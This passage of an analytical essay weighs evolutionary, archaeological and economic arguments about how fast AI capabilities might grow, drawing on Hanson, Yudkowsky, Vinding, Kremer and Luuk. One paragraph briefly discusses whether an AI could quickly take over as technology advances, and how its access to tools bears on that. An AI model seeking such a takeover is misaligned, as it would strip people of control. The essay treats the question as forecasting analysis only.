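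Hanson's sequence combines the brain size of individual animals with the output of whole economies, two quantities that he says aren't directly comparable. The causes of growth also changed. Brains grew through natural selection. Farming began, in his view, once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He suspects that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

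Economic growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and another 60 times as fast with industry, but people's brains hardly changed. Intelligence, in the sense of individual cognitive ability, therefore can't be what accelerated. Humanity's ability to achieve its goals arguably did accelerate, but that ability includes tools, knowledge and institutions.

Hanson thinks another jump in economic growth is possible. He writes that if growth sped up by 60 to 250 times again, the economy would double in a week to a month, but dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He expects the cause to be machines that can do most mental work as well as people, because factories could produce them much faster than parents and schools can raise new workers. The machines would not have to keep getting more intelligent. The forecast relies on very few earlier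 jumps, and Hanson calls identifying any before farming very speculative.

### From past acceleration to future acceleration

The argument from evolution to AI has four steps:

1. Change has accelerated since life began.
2. It accelerated because each stage built on the results of earlier ones.
3. AI development works in the same way.
4. Acceleration will therefore continue.

The first step is well supported for human economic output over the past ten thousand years, despite the steady growth of recent decades. For biology, its support depends on which events someone chooses to count.

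An obvious objection to the second and third steps is that natural selection differs greatly from engineering. Selection has no foresight and tests a variant by whether it survives and reproduces, while an engineer can reject a bad design before building it. Defenders usually reply, correctly, that both build on earlier results. New adaptations make further adaptations possible, much as scientific discoveries lead to others.

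But building on earlier results doesn't guarantee acceleration. Bricklayers put each row on the one below, and the wall doesn't rise any faster as it gets higher. In the model of AI research, progress speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*, and the history of life doesn't provide either number for AI.

Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, objects to this use of history for another reason. The better cats that natural selection produced didn't improve natural selection, just as scientists' discoveries didn't improve their brains. There were exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which changed how selection worked. An AI system that could rewrite itself would constantly change its own designer, so Yudkowsky sees no reason for its growth to follow the old curve.

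Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether history supports this distinction. Hanson argues that if changes to the designer matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in growth. Yudkowsky had given writing and science as examples of such changes, but Hanson thinks that farming led to writing and that scientific thinking alone did not start industry. Yudkowsky replies that growth in numbers is the wrong measure. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy, the same supply of prey may support fewer wolves. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves him without a historical measure to support his own view.

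The last step is the weakest. History is a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is the highest possible, since anyone who assumed this before farming or industry would have been wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about dates. A fifty-year pause in the age of the dinosaurs would be invisible on Kurzweil's plot, but one starting now would move his predicted singularity from 2045 to 2095.

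## The comparison between chimpanzees and humans

Another argument from evolution needs no curve, only a comparison between two species. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and their brains have mostly the same parts, but people have walked on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes why the comparison seems compelling: humans are like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and they control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. Machines somewhat smarter than people might gain a similar advantage over us. The argument has four premises:

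1. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
2. A modest improvement in individual brains caused the difference.
3. Improvements beyond the human level would bring gains of a similar size.
4. AI developers, or AI systems themselves, can make such improvements at least as easily as evolution made the earlier ones.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The others need evidence about how brains evolved and what people did with them.

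### Yudkowsky's evidence from fossils and genetics

Yudkowsky uses human evolution mainly to support the third premise. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, or worth much less, we might expect improvements to run out not far above the human level. He sees no sign of such diminishing returns in the record of the hominids, by which he means humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

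Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from how the brains work, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If a bigger brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He still draws a conclusion from size, because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the animal would do better to use the saved energy for its immune system, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting because light has become better value.

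Yudkowsky next allots roughly 3.2 million years to the step from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain about the size of an ape's, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years to the step from there to modern humans. The second step didn't take ten times as long as the first. He recognizes that these species, like Kurzweil's milestones, are arbitrary markers, but says that brain size, tools and signs of speech also seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly increasing pace. He also argues that if progress had become much harder, other species should nearly have caught up with the leader. Among the millions of poisonous species, for example, none is far ahead of all the rest.

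A steady pace could still hide growing difficulty if natural selection was acting more and more strongly on brains. Yudkowsky answers this with two formulas from genetics. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, then in a population of *N*

chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2*s*,

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations (roughly 220,000 years). If the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

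The comparison is a good argument against a steep fall in reproductive benefit, but that isn't the same as a steep fall in gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had only one child. He also accepts that if hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed smartest, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. He notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so there has probably been no strong selection for larger brains recently. The evidence covers growth in intelligence only up to the human level, and it gives some reason to expect that growth can continue but doesn't show how far.

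### Evolution as a guide to engineering

Yudkowsky also cautions that intelligence may look easier to evolve than it was, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to study its history. He imagines a crowd of people who each have five hours to pick five locks, although every lock takes at least ten hours on average and some take a hundred. The few who open all five will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones. Similarly, we can't infer much about the odds of a very unlikely step from how long it took on Earth. He argues, however, that such steps should be spread across the whole history of life, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and humans. This seems reasonable, but some earlier step could still have been extremely improbable.

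Yudkowsky also cautions that a step can be hard for evolution and easy for engineers. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because it can't plan ahead and a wheel has few useful intermediate forms. He expects engineers to find every stage of intelligence easier than evolution did, but he admits that some stages could become much easier and others only slightly. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI system at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach the modern human level, but he can't rule it out.

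AI has since developed in a different order from animals. Our ancestors had good eyesight long before any of them did mathematics, while the leading AI systems of 2026 can prove difficult theorems but still misread simple pictures. So a short step in evolution needn't be a short step in AI, and the fourth premise depends much more on evidence from AI research than from fossils.

### Brain size and technology over two million years

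The second premise is that better brains made people powerful. Fossil skulls provide a partial test, because the space inside a skull shows how large the brain was. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected 985 measurements of skulls from the past 10 million years and looked for dates when the rate of brain growth changed. Brains stayed at about 450 cubic centimeters (cc) from 3.5 to 2 million years ago. In their main analysis, which leaves out two late species with small brains, growth sped up sharply about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago.

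Their fitted rates imply growth of about 124% per million years in the first period and 55% in the second. A brain that started at 450 cc would have reached about 740 cc by the end of the first period and 1,410 cc by the end of the second, gaining an average of about 470 cc per million years and then about 450. The percentage rate fell by more than half, but growth in cubic centimeters hardly changed, which fits the nearly straight line Yudkowsky describes.

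Other researchers find different patterns in much the same fossils. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies covering 233 specimens. It finds that brains grew between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, changed little for the next 800,000 years, then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 285 skulls and adjusts for body size. It finds that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species. None of these studies suggests that growth slowed as brains approached the modern size. But if Gingerich is right about the long pause, Yudkowsky's account of steady improvement is too simple.

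Researchers disagree more about how brain size changed over the last few thousand years. DeSilva and colleagues estimated that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, at a rate that would make them about 11% smaller today. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains by relying on knowledge stored in writing and in other people's heads, and compared this with the division of labor among ants.

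Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, replied that the data couldn't support this. More than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the skulls within each century to keep the large recent samples from dominating, they found no significant change over 300,000 years.

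DeSilva's group defended the claim of a decline in brain size in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). They objected that averaging by century gives one unusual old skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 cc and recent ones averaged 1,304 cc. An older collection of 5,288 recent skulls from 122 populations averaged 1,349 cc, which still implies a fall of more than 100 cc. Smaller bodies may explain part of the fall, but only about 22 cc by one estimate.

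The reply makes a good case that brains are smaller now than in the last ice age, since the difference appears in comparisons with several modern samples. When the decline began is much less certain. The group showed that skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago differ in size, but those skulls would also differ if the decline had begun 10,000 years ago.

The next table compares brain size with technology. The dates for early tools come from a 2026 review by the archaeologist Alastair Key in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The second, third and fourth brain volumes come from applying the fitted growth rates to a starting volume of 450 cc.

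| Time | Typical brain volume | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | 450 cc | Oldest known stone tools |
| 1.76 million years ago | 590 cc | Stone tools shaped on two faces |
| 780,000 years ago | 1,000 cc | Definite use of fire |
| 400,000 years ago | 1,190 cc | Wooden spears and structures |
| 77,000–70,000 years ago | 1,460 cc | Finely worked stone points in southern Africa |
| Today | 1,300–1,350 cc | Computers and spacecraft |

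For most of this period, brains grew and tools slowly improved. Technology then advanced enormously without further brain growth. By 300,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* had brains at least as large as ours, but farming began only in the last 4% of the time since. This is a problem for the second premise whether brains have since shrunk or stayed the same size.

Intelligence depends on more than brain size. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a meter tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cc but made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Brains can also improve without growing. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* reports that some early *Homo sapiens* had modern faces but longer, less rounded braincases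 than ours. A change in how the brain was organized could have helped people make better tools during the ice age, but it is much less likely to explain the progress from the first farms to the first spacecraft.

### The power of a person without inherited tools

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that people who make the comparison credit individual brains with what many generations achieved together. A human brain accomplishes little in isolation. Unlike chimpanzees, people can learn language, learn readily from others and cooperate closely within their groups. These traits let them build up knowledge and tools over thousands of years. Early humans could presumably have learned modern science if someone had been there to teach it.

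Even a brilliant mind needs a way to act. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding disputes the claim some people make that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. He points out that an intelligent person without arms or legs would lack the tools to escape from one.

Evidence about hands supports this. Key reports that people with longer fingers and a stronger grip use stone flakes more efficiently, and that chimpanzees lack a separate muscle that people use to bend the thumb forcefully. A hominid hand from 1.42 million years ago had a bony projection that steadies the middle finger's joint against heavy loads. The projection may have made large stone tools possible, or using such tools may have favored hands that had it. Key thinks it will be hard to establish which came first.

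Vinding also thinks the most important steps can't happen twice. Going from no symbolic language to science, or from no accumulated technology to a great deal of it, is a "zero-to-one" change. A machine could predict the planets' movements slightly better than we can, but that improvement would be small compared with having physics at all.

This is a good objection to assuming that the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans will repeat, but a weaker argument that no comparable gap lies ahead. Yudkowsky points out that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new gains keep coming. Some future ability might also look like a step from zero to one to those who have it, even if we can't yet name it.

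### A threshold for culture

The best reply to Vinding is that culture depends on brains. A chimpanzee given access to human books would not learn physics. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold of intelligence that let them benefit from culture, so a fairly small improvement in brains had enormous consequences. Vinding quotes a version of this reply from a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, which also suggests that there might be a similar threshold for machines that improve themselves.

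Computer models show how such a threshold could arise. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations in which a larger brain lowers an individual's chance of survival but can hold more useful knowledge, which raises it. Each simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, who have no useful knowledge and can learn from experience or from others. Knowledge can then accumulate over the generations. As it does, there is more to learn, which favors larger brains, and larger brains hold more knowledge. This feedback takes off only under narrow conditions, including accurate learning from others. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* describes another set of simulations, in which a takeoff required a minimum starting ability to learn, both alone and from others.

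Models like these can't prove that human evolution worked this way, because the researchers assume that larger brains hold more knowledge. But the models do make it doubtful that the question "brains or culture?" has one answer. If each caused the other to grow, dividing the credit between them is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. Püschel and colleagues found faster growth in later species, which is consistent with such a feedback loop.

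The timing is less clear. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture (knowledge and technique that build up over generations) to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Farming began long after this period, so if there was a threshold, crossing it started a very long process.

Vinding doubts that there is a single threshold, because people benefit from culture to very different degrees and a mathematical genius may be bad at dealing with others. He thinks progress crosses many smaller thresholds, as when better materials let people harvest more energy, which helps them make better materials. This describes later technology reasonably well, but it doesn't exclude an earlier threshold in the ability to learn from others, which could depend on several mental abilities at once.

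Even if people did cross a threshold, machines would need to cross a second one to make a similar jump. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may have only just begun to share knowledge, because we can talk but can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another. He also gives the opposing view, that going from no sharing to a little sharing might have mattered more than all the improvements still to come.

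Which view is right depends on how knowledge builds up. Suppose each generation passes on a fixed share of what it knows and discovers one new unit. Knowledge then levels off at

1/(1 − share passed on).

In this model, the level is 1 if people pass on nothing, 2 if they pass on half, 10 if they pass on 90% and 100 if they pass on 99%. Most of the gain comes from the last few percentage points, so a species could have had culture for a long time and still be far from its full benefits. But writing and computers already preserve most of what people choose to record, so to gain a comparable advantage from better sharing, machines would have to be much better at finding, understanding or using that knowledge.

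### AI systems that begin with human knowledge

AI systems don't have to repeat humanity's slow accumulation of knowledge, because they are trained on a large part of what people have written down. In mathematics, they already build on this knowledge well enough to make new discoveries. If culture explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, these systems start with much of what made humans powerful. This is a reason to think they could reach roughly human levels of achievement quickly, at least where written knowledge is enough.

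Access to human knowledge is a weaker reason to expect AI systems to go far beyond human level than to expect them to reach it, because people have the same access. Chimpanzees had no access to human culture. To exceed our power by as much as we exceed that of chimpanzees, AI would have to use the shared knowledge far better than we do, or build up a large stock of its own that we couldn't use.

If individual brains explain most of the difference, the first route looks more promising. A slightly better mind might see connections that every human reader has missed. But Vinding uses chess to argue that minds may have less room to improve beyond the human level than people imagine. A beginner is rated about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. By this measure, the best player is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

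The chess example also supports the other side. With a gap of about 700 points, the best human would score only about 1.5% against the perfect player, so a fairly small lead in ability can be nearly as good as an unlimited one in a direct contest. Perfect play also sets a ceiling in chess, and science and engineering may have no similar ceiling just above human ability.

Better tools might make small differences in intelligence matter more. In the Stone Age, someone slightly cleverer than everyone else could make a slightly better spear, whereas a slightly better programmer today can affect millions of computers. One speaker in the conversation Vinding answers infers that a quick takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding replies that everyone else's tools improve too, and that a machine trying to take over would have more technology to master. Both effects are real,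 so the likelihood of a quick takeover depends on who controls the tools and how easily an AI system could get access to them.

Rivals can also copy from each other, which chimpanzees couldn't do. Yudkowsky notes that hominids kept pulling ahead partly because their genetic improvements didn't spread to chimpanzees, while poorer countries can catch up by importing knowledge from richer ones. Some of the advantages of AI can spread too, since one company can copy another's methods and people can use a medicine that an AI system discovers. But people can't copy the system's speed or skill at finding new medicines into their own brains.

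## Knowledge as a separate factor in growth

If people owe much of their power to inherited knowledge, a model of intelligence growth needs a separate variable for that knowledge. Otherwise a forecaster can't tell whether a system improved because it reasons better or because it has more facts to reason from.

### How knowledge and intelligence limit each other

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes a way to separate knowledge from intelligence. A system's knowledge is the set of experimentally confirmed claims that it can look up without doing new experiments. Its intelligence is how well it chooses which further claims to test. To compare two systems, a researcher would give them the same knowledge and computing budget, ask each for a ranked list of hypotheses, and test the hypotheses. The system whose hypotheses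 pass more often is more intelligent, with those it ranked near the top counting for more.

A system becomes more knowledgeable when it gains access to a new textbook, and more intelligent when it makes better guesses from the same textbook. The two changes are hard to separate in real AI models because training gives a model facts and reasoning skills at the same time.

Luuk uses Archimedes to show how a lack of knowledge limits intelligence. Archimedes worked out the surface area and volume of a sphere in the third century BC, but he had no realistic chance of discovering relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements of light that prompted Einstein's theory. People much less brilliant than Archimedes can now solve problems that defeated him. Knowledge alone isn't enough either, since a library produces no discoveries if nobody can understand the books.

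Luuk represents this dependence by multiplying intelligence by knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a system has intelligence of 0.9 and knowledge of 0.2, the product is 0.18. Raising its intelligence to the maximum adds 0.02, while doubling its knowledge adds 0.18. Luuk doesn't offer this as a precise law. He also allows that knowledge can help on its own, because following a recipe takes much less intelligence than inventing it.

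### The collective brain

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. People copy the most successful members of their group, make changes, and pass on the results. This produces cumulative culture, including techniques that no individual could recreate in a lifetime. Explorers of normal intelligence have often died in places where local people lived comfortably using inherited techniques.

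Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sources of new ideas:

- Accidents can reveal something useful. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove.
- People can combine existing ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population.
- Small improvements can add up. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

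These are selected examples, and Muthukrishna and Henrich say that nobody has systematically measured how much each source contributes. Individual ability can also still matter. Many people could have seen rubber touch a stove, but Goodyear already knew what problem the rubber industry needed to solve.

Combining ideas is one way that knowledge could speed up its own growth. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs are useless, however, and somebody has to find the good ones. People don't always need to understand why a good one works. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later review, cites experiments in which participants improved solutions through selective copying without understanding the causes.

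Knowledge and intelligence can also increase each other. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that culture gives people better mental tools, which may help explain why IQ scores rose so much during the last century. A model can still treat them as two quantities, but it may need to let each affect the other.

### Do larger populations keep more knowledge?

If knowledge depends on how many people share it, an isolated group could lose some of it without any change in their brains. Tasmania is the best-known possible case. People could walk there from mainland Australia until rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, counts about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and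 many-pronged fishing spears.

Some of this difference seems to have come from losses. At one Tasmanian site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record. Henrich also lists fishing among the likely losses, but acknowledges a rival theory that the old fish bones came from seals' stomachs.

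In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but luck or experiment makes a few of them better. In each generation, average skill changes by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A group can keep a skill only if *N*, the number of learners, is at least *e*^(*a*/*b* − 0.577), where *a* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and *b* is how much the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to produce at least one copy that beats the original, which everyone can then imitate.

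| *a*/*b* (how hard the skill is to copy) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical skill. By this formula, a group of that size could keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but would gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. Simple techniques could improve while complex ones declined, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

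Henrich doubts that the climate explains the missing tools. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. They also cite studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone learned only from a parent,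 or copied the most common behavior, population size had no consistent effect on skill.

Henrich had considered the case where some learners copy their parents and the rest copy the most skilled person. His model then changes more slowly but needs the same minimum population. This answers the objection well if enough people copy the most skilled person, but not if hardly anyone does. The objection about bone points is more damaging, because the model predicts that a shrinking group will lose its hardest skills first.

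Comparisons between many societies give mixed results. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied fishing tools in ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they counted a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a crab trap with 16 working parts as 16. Larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern among small farming and herding societies, even after allowing for the risks to their food supply.

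However, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only these two supported population size. Neither accounted for specialization. Larger societies may have better tools because they can have more specialists, who have time to master difficult crafts. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) still describes the population hypothesis as highly debated, and mentions evidence that it works better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

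Laboratory results conflict too. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sets of experiments in which successive groups of participants became more skilled when they could learn from more people, provided the task was complex enough. However, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports that the flight distance of paper planes improved over successive groups when each participant could copy one earlier person, but not when they could copy two or four. The larger groups had better planes available, but the extra designs may have overloaded people's working memory.

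Individual reasoning can affect how much a group gains from shared knowledge. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could make in the same time. Large groups with only partial contact between their members did best, but participants' reasoning ability also mattered.

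This evidence doesn't establish that population size alone determines how much a society knows. But Vaesen and colleagues' main alternative explanations are specialization, population pressure and environmental risk, none of which requires better brains. So the dispute is about what causes technology to change while intelligence stays much the same.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Inventing a better plow costs the same whether a thousand people will use it or a million. A larger population has more potential inventors, so everyone can have more inventions to use. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds an economic model on this fact.

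1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and new inventions build on existing technology. Technology, *A*, therefore grows in proportion to the number of people, *P*, times existing technology: d*A*/d*t* = *g* × *P* × *A*. The constant *g* is each person's research productivity.
2. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less food than the last. If *s* is land's share of output, income per person is *A*/*P*^*s*.
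3. Population rises until income per person falls back to the level at which population stops growing. *P*^*s* therefore stays proportional to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of population is 1/*s* times that of technology.
4. Combining these equations gives d*P*/d*t* = (*g*/*s*) × *P*².

Kremer puts *s* at about one-third, as a generous estimate, so a 1% improvement in technology would support about 3% more people. The last equation is the power law with an exponent of 2, so population growth is hyperbolic. But *g* is constant, so individuals do not become more intelligent.

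This could explain the population curve that von Foerster and his colleagues extended to November 2026. The table uses Kremer's population figures, most of which are rough estimates. If the model were exactly right, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
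| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4.45 billion | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of about 7, while the growth rate varies by a factor of almost 7,000, which is a decent fit for such a simple model. Other periods fit less well. Growth after 5000 BC was about ten times as fast as expected from the figures for 1800 and 1960, and the population fell during the Black Death. Hanson's sequence of growth modes fits economic history more closely than a hyperbola does, so the acceleration may have come in jumps.

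Kremer finds further support by comparing regions that had no contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population. He accepts that research productivity also depends on income and institutions, which may be why some very populous countries have produced relatively little research.

The hyperbola stopped fitting population growth after the 1960s because better technology no longer produced proportionally more people. Kremer can account for this by letting population adjust gradually. Incomes then have time to rise, and population growth eventually falls if richer people have fewer children.

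### Why more factors can mean faster growth

Growth in Kremer's model can be explosive even if ideas get harder to find. As in the model of AI research, we can represent this by replacing *A* in the first equation with *A*^(1 − *β*). In the next table, technology initially grows at 10% a year, and *s* is one-third.

| Effect of each invention | Population fixed | Population grows with technology |
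|---|---|---|
| Adds a constant percentage (*β* = 0) | Exponential growth | Infinity in year 3.3 |
| Adds a constant amount (*β* = 1) | Linear growth | Infinity in year 5 |
| Adds less and less (*β* = 2) | Slower than linear growth | Infinity in year 10 |

All of these cases have a finite-time singularity when technology and population raise each other, but none does when population is fixed. Growth is hyperbolic whenever *β* is less than 1/*s*, which is 3 here. In the earlier model of AI research with fixed computing power, hyperbolic growth required *β* to be less than *λ*, and therefore less than 1 even if researchers duplicated none of each other's work.

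Growth can be more explosive in a multidimensional model than in a model with intelligence alone. If knowledge grows along with the number of researchers, growth that would otherwise slow can become explosive.

AI systems could replace people in this loop. Income from better technology could buy more computers to run more AI researchers, who would improve technology further. The number of researchers would then depend on how quickly companies could supply the computers, rather than on how many children people choose to have.

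### Knowledge that requires experiments

In Kremer's model, a larger population immediately produces better technology. In many fields, however, a new idea is of little use until someone has tested it. Luuk, who works for Pfizer, gives the example of drug discovery. There may be around 10^33 molecules that could plausibly be drugs. Chemists need days or weeks to make a promising one, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

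Mathematics is the main exception because proofs don't require experiments. Engineers can also rely on calculations instead of new experiments when they apply a well-tested theory to a familiar kind of problem. Luuk's argument is strongest where existing theory leaves several answers possible.

To estimate how much intelligence can speed up such work, Luuk imagines an agent choosing from a list of hypotheses. With probability *q*, the quality of its choices, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share *u* of the hypotheses is useful, then

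chance of picking a useful hypothesis = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *u*.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful. An agent with a quality of 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. An agent with a quality of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. If all tests take equally long, the better agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of useful hypotheses | Success at quality 0.9 | Success at quality 0.1 | Speed-up |
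|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0× |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7× |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8× |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3× |
| 0.1% | 90.01% | 10.09% | 8.9× |

The speed-up can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, however rare the useful hypotheses are. When most hypotheses are useful, even random choices work well, so intelligence saves little time.

Luuk also simulated agents searching through 100 real hypotheses mixed with 900 useless ones. The agents began with a tenth of the real ones confirmed, and could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Each digital test took one unit of time and each physical test took 100. The table shows the average time needed to find every improvement available to an agent.

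| Quality of choices | Digital tests | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| 1 (perfect) | 9.4 | 902 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. The poor chooser with digital tests finished about ten times as fast as the perfect chooser with physical tests. Luuk also made the physical hypotheses depend more on one another, but most of the gap follows directly from making each test take 100 times as long. The simulation illustrates the effect of slow tests but isn't evidence of how slow real tests have to be.

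### Could a cleverer agent beat the bound?

The limit of 9 depends on the quality assigned to the weaker agent. If human researchers had a quality of 0.009, an agent with a quality of 0.9 could be up to 100 times as fast. Luuk includes this case, but nobody has measured where real scientists fall on the scale, so we can't use the limit of 9 to predict how much AI would speed up science.

The formula also assumes that every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. A more intelligent agent might invent a faster test or a better instrument. Suppose two agents each need 100 useful results, useful hypotheses are extremely rare, and a test takes 100 days. An agent with a quality of 0.1 needs about 1,000 tests, or 100,000 days, while one with a quality of 0.9 needs about 111 tests, or 11,100 days. If the second agent first spends 300 days developing a method that cuts each test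 to 10 days, it finishes in about 1,410 days. That is about 71 times as fast as the first agent, well beyond the supposed limit.

Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis that needs testing. This is correct, and the example includes 300 days for that testing, but a method can save many times the time spent testing it. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves out this possibility.

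Running experiments at the same time could also save time. If ten experiments each take a year and none depends on another, a laboratory with enough equipment can finish them all in a year. It must run them one after another if each experiment's design depends on the previous result, though a good theory might make some of them unnecessary.

The assumption of a fixed pool of hypotheses is at least as important. Both agents choose from the same list, so the weaker one will eventually find anything the stronger one can. In Luuk's simulation, agents of every quality ended at about the same level and differed only in how long they took. But a stronger agent might think of a hypothesis that the weaker one never would, in which case the speed-up would have no limit.

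A changing pool of hypotheses helps the weaker agent in one way, because each time the agent rules out a useless hypothesis, the remaining pool gets slightly better. This is one reason an agent that chose almost entirely at random was only 77 times slower than the agent with a quality of 0.9 in the digital simulation, when under the formula it could have been nearly 1,000 times slower.

The bound therefore holds only for agents that use the same tests on the same hypotheses. Slow experiments can still delay an agent that isn't subject to the bound. For example, a cleverer agent might find an early sign that predicts the side effects a drug will have after ten years. Checking that the sign is reliable could still take ten years, unless the records of earlier patients already contained the answer.

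## Tools, computing power and the slowest input

People need equipment for experiments and for almost everything else they achieve. In a single-dimension model this need hardly matters, because a clever enough system soon designs whatever it lacks. Vinding thinks this view misjudges how technology develops, and contrasts two models of progress.

- In the cognition model, the thinking of individual people is by far the main bottleneck. Once machines think better than people do, that bottleneck disappears, and the economy might double every few months or weeks.
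- In the toolbox model, human thinking is one tool among many. Engineers also depend on instruments, computers, factories and power stations to build the next generation of tools. Better thinking helps, but the rest of the toolbox still limits progress, which continues at roughly its old pace.

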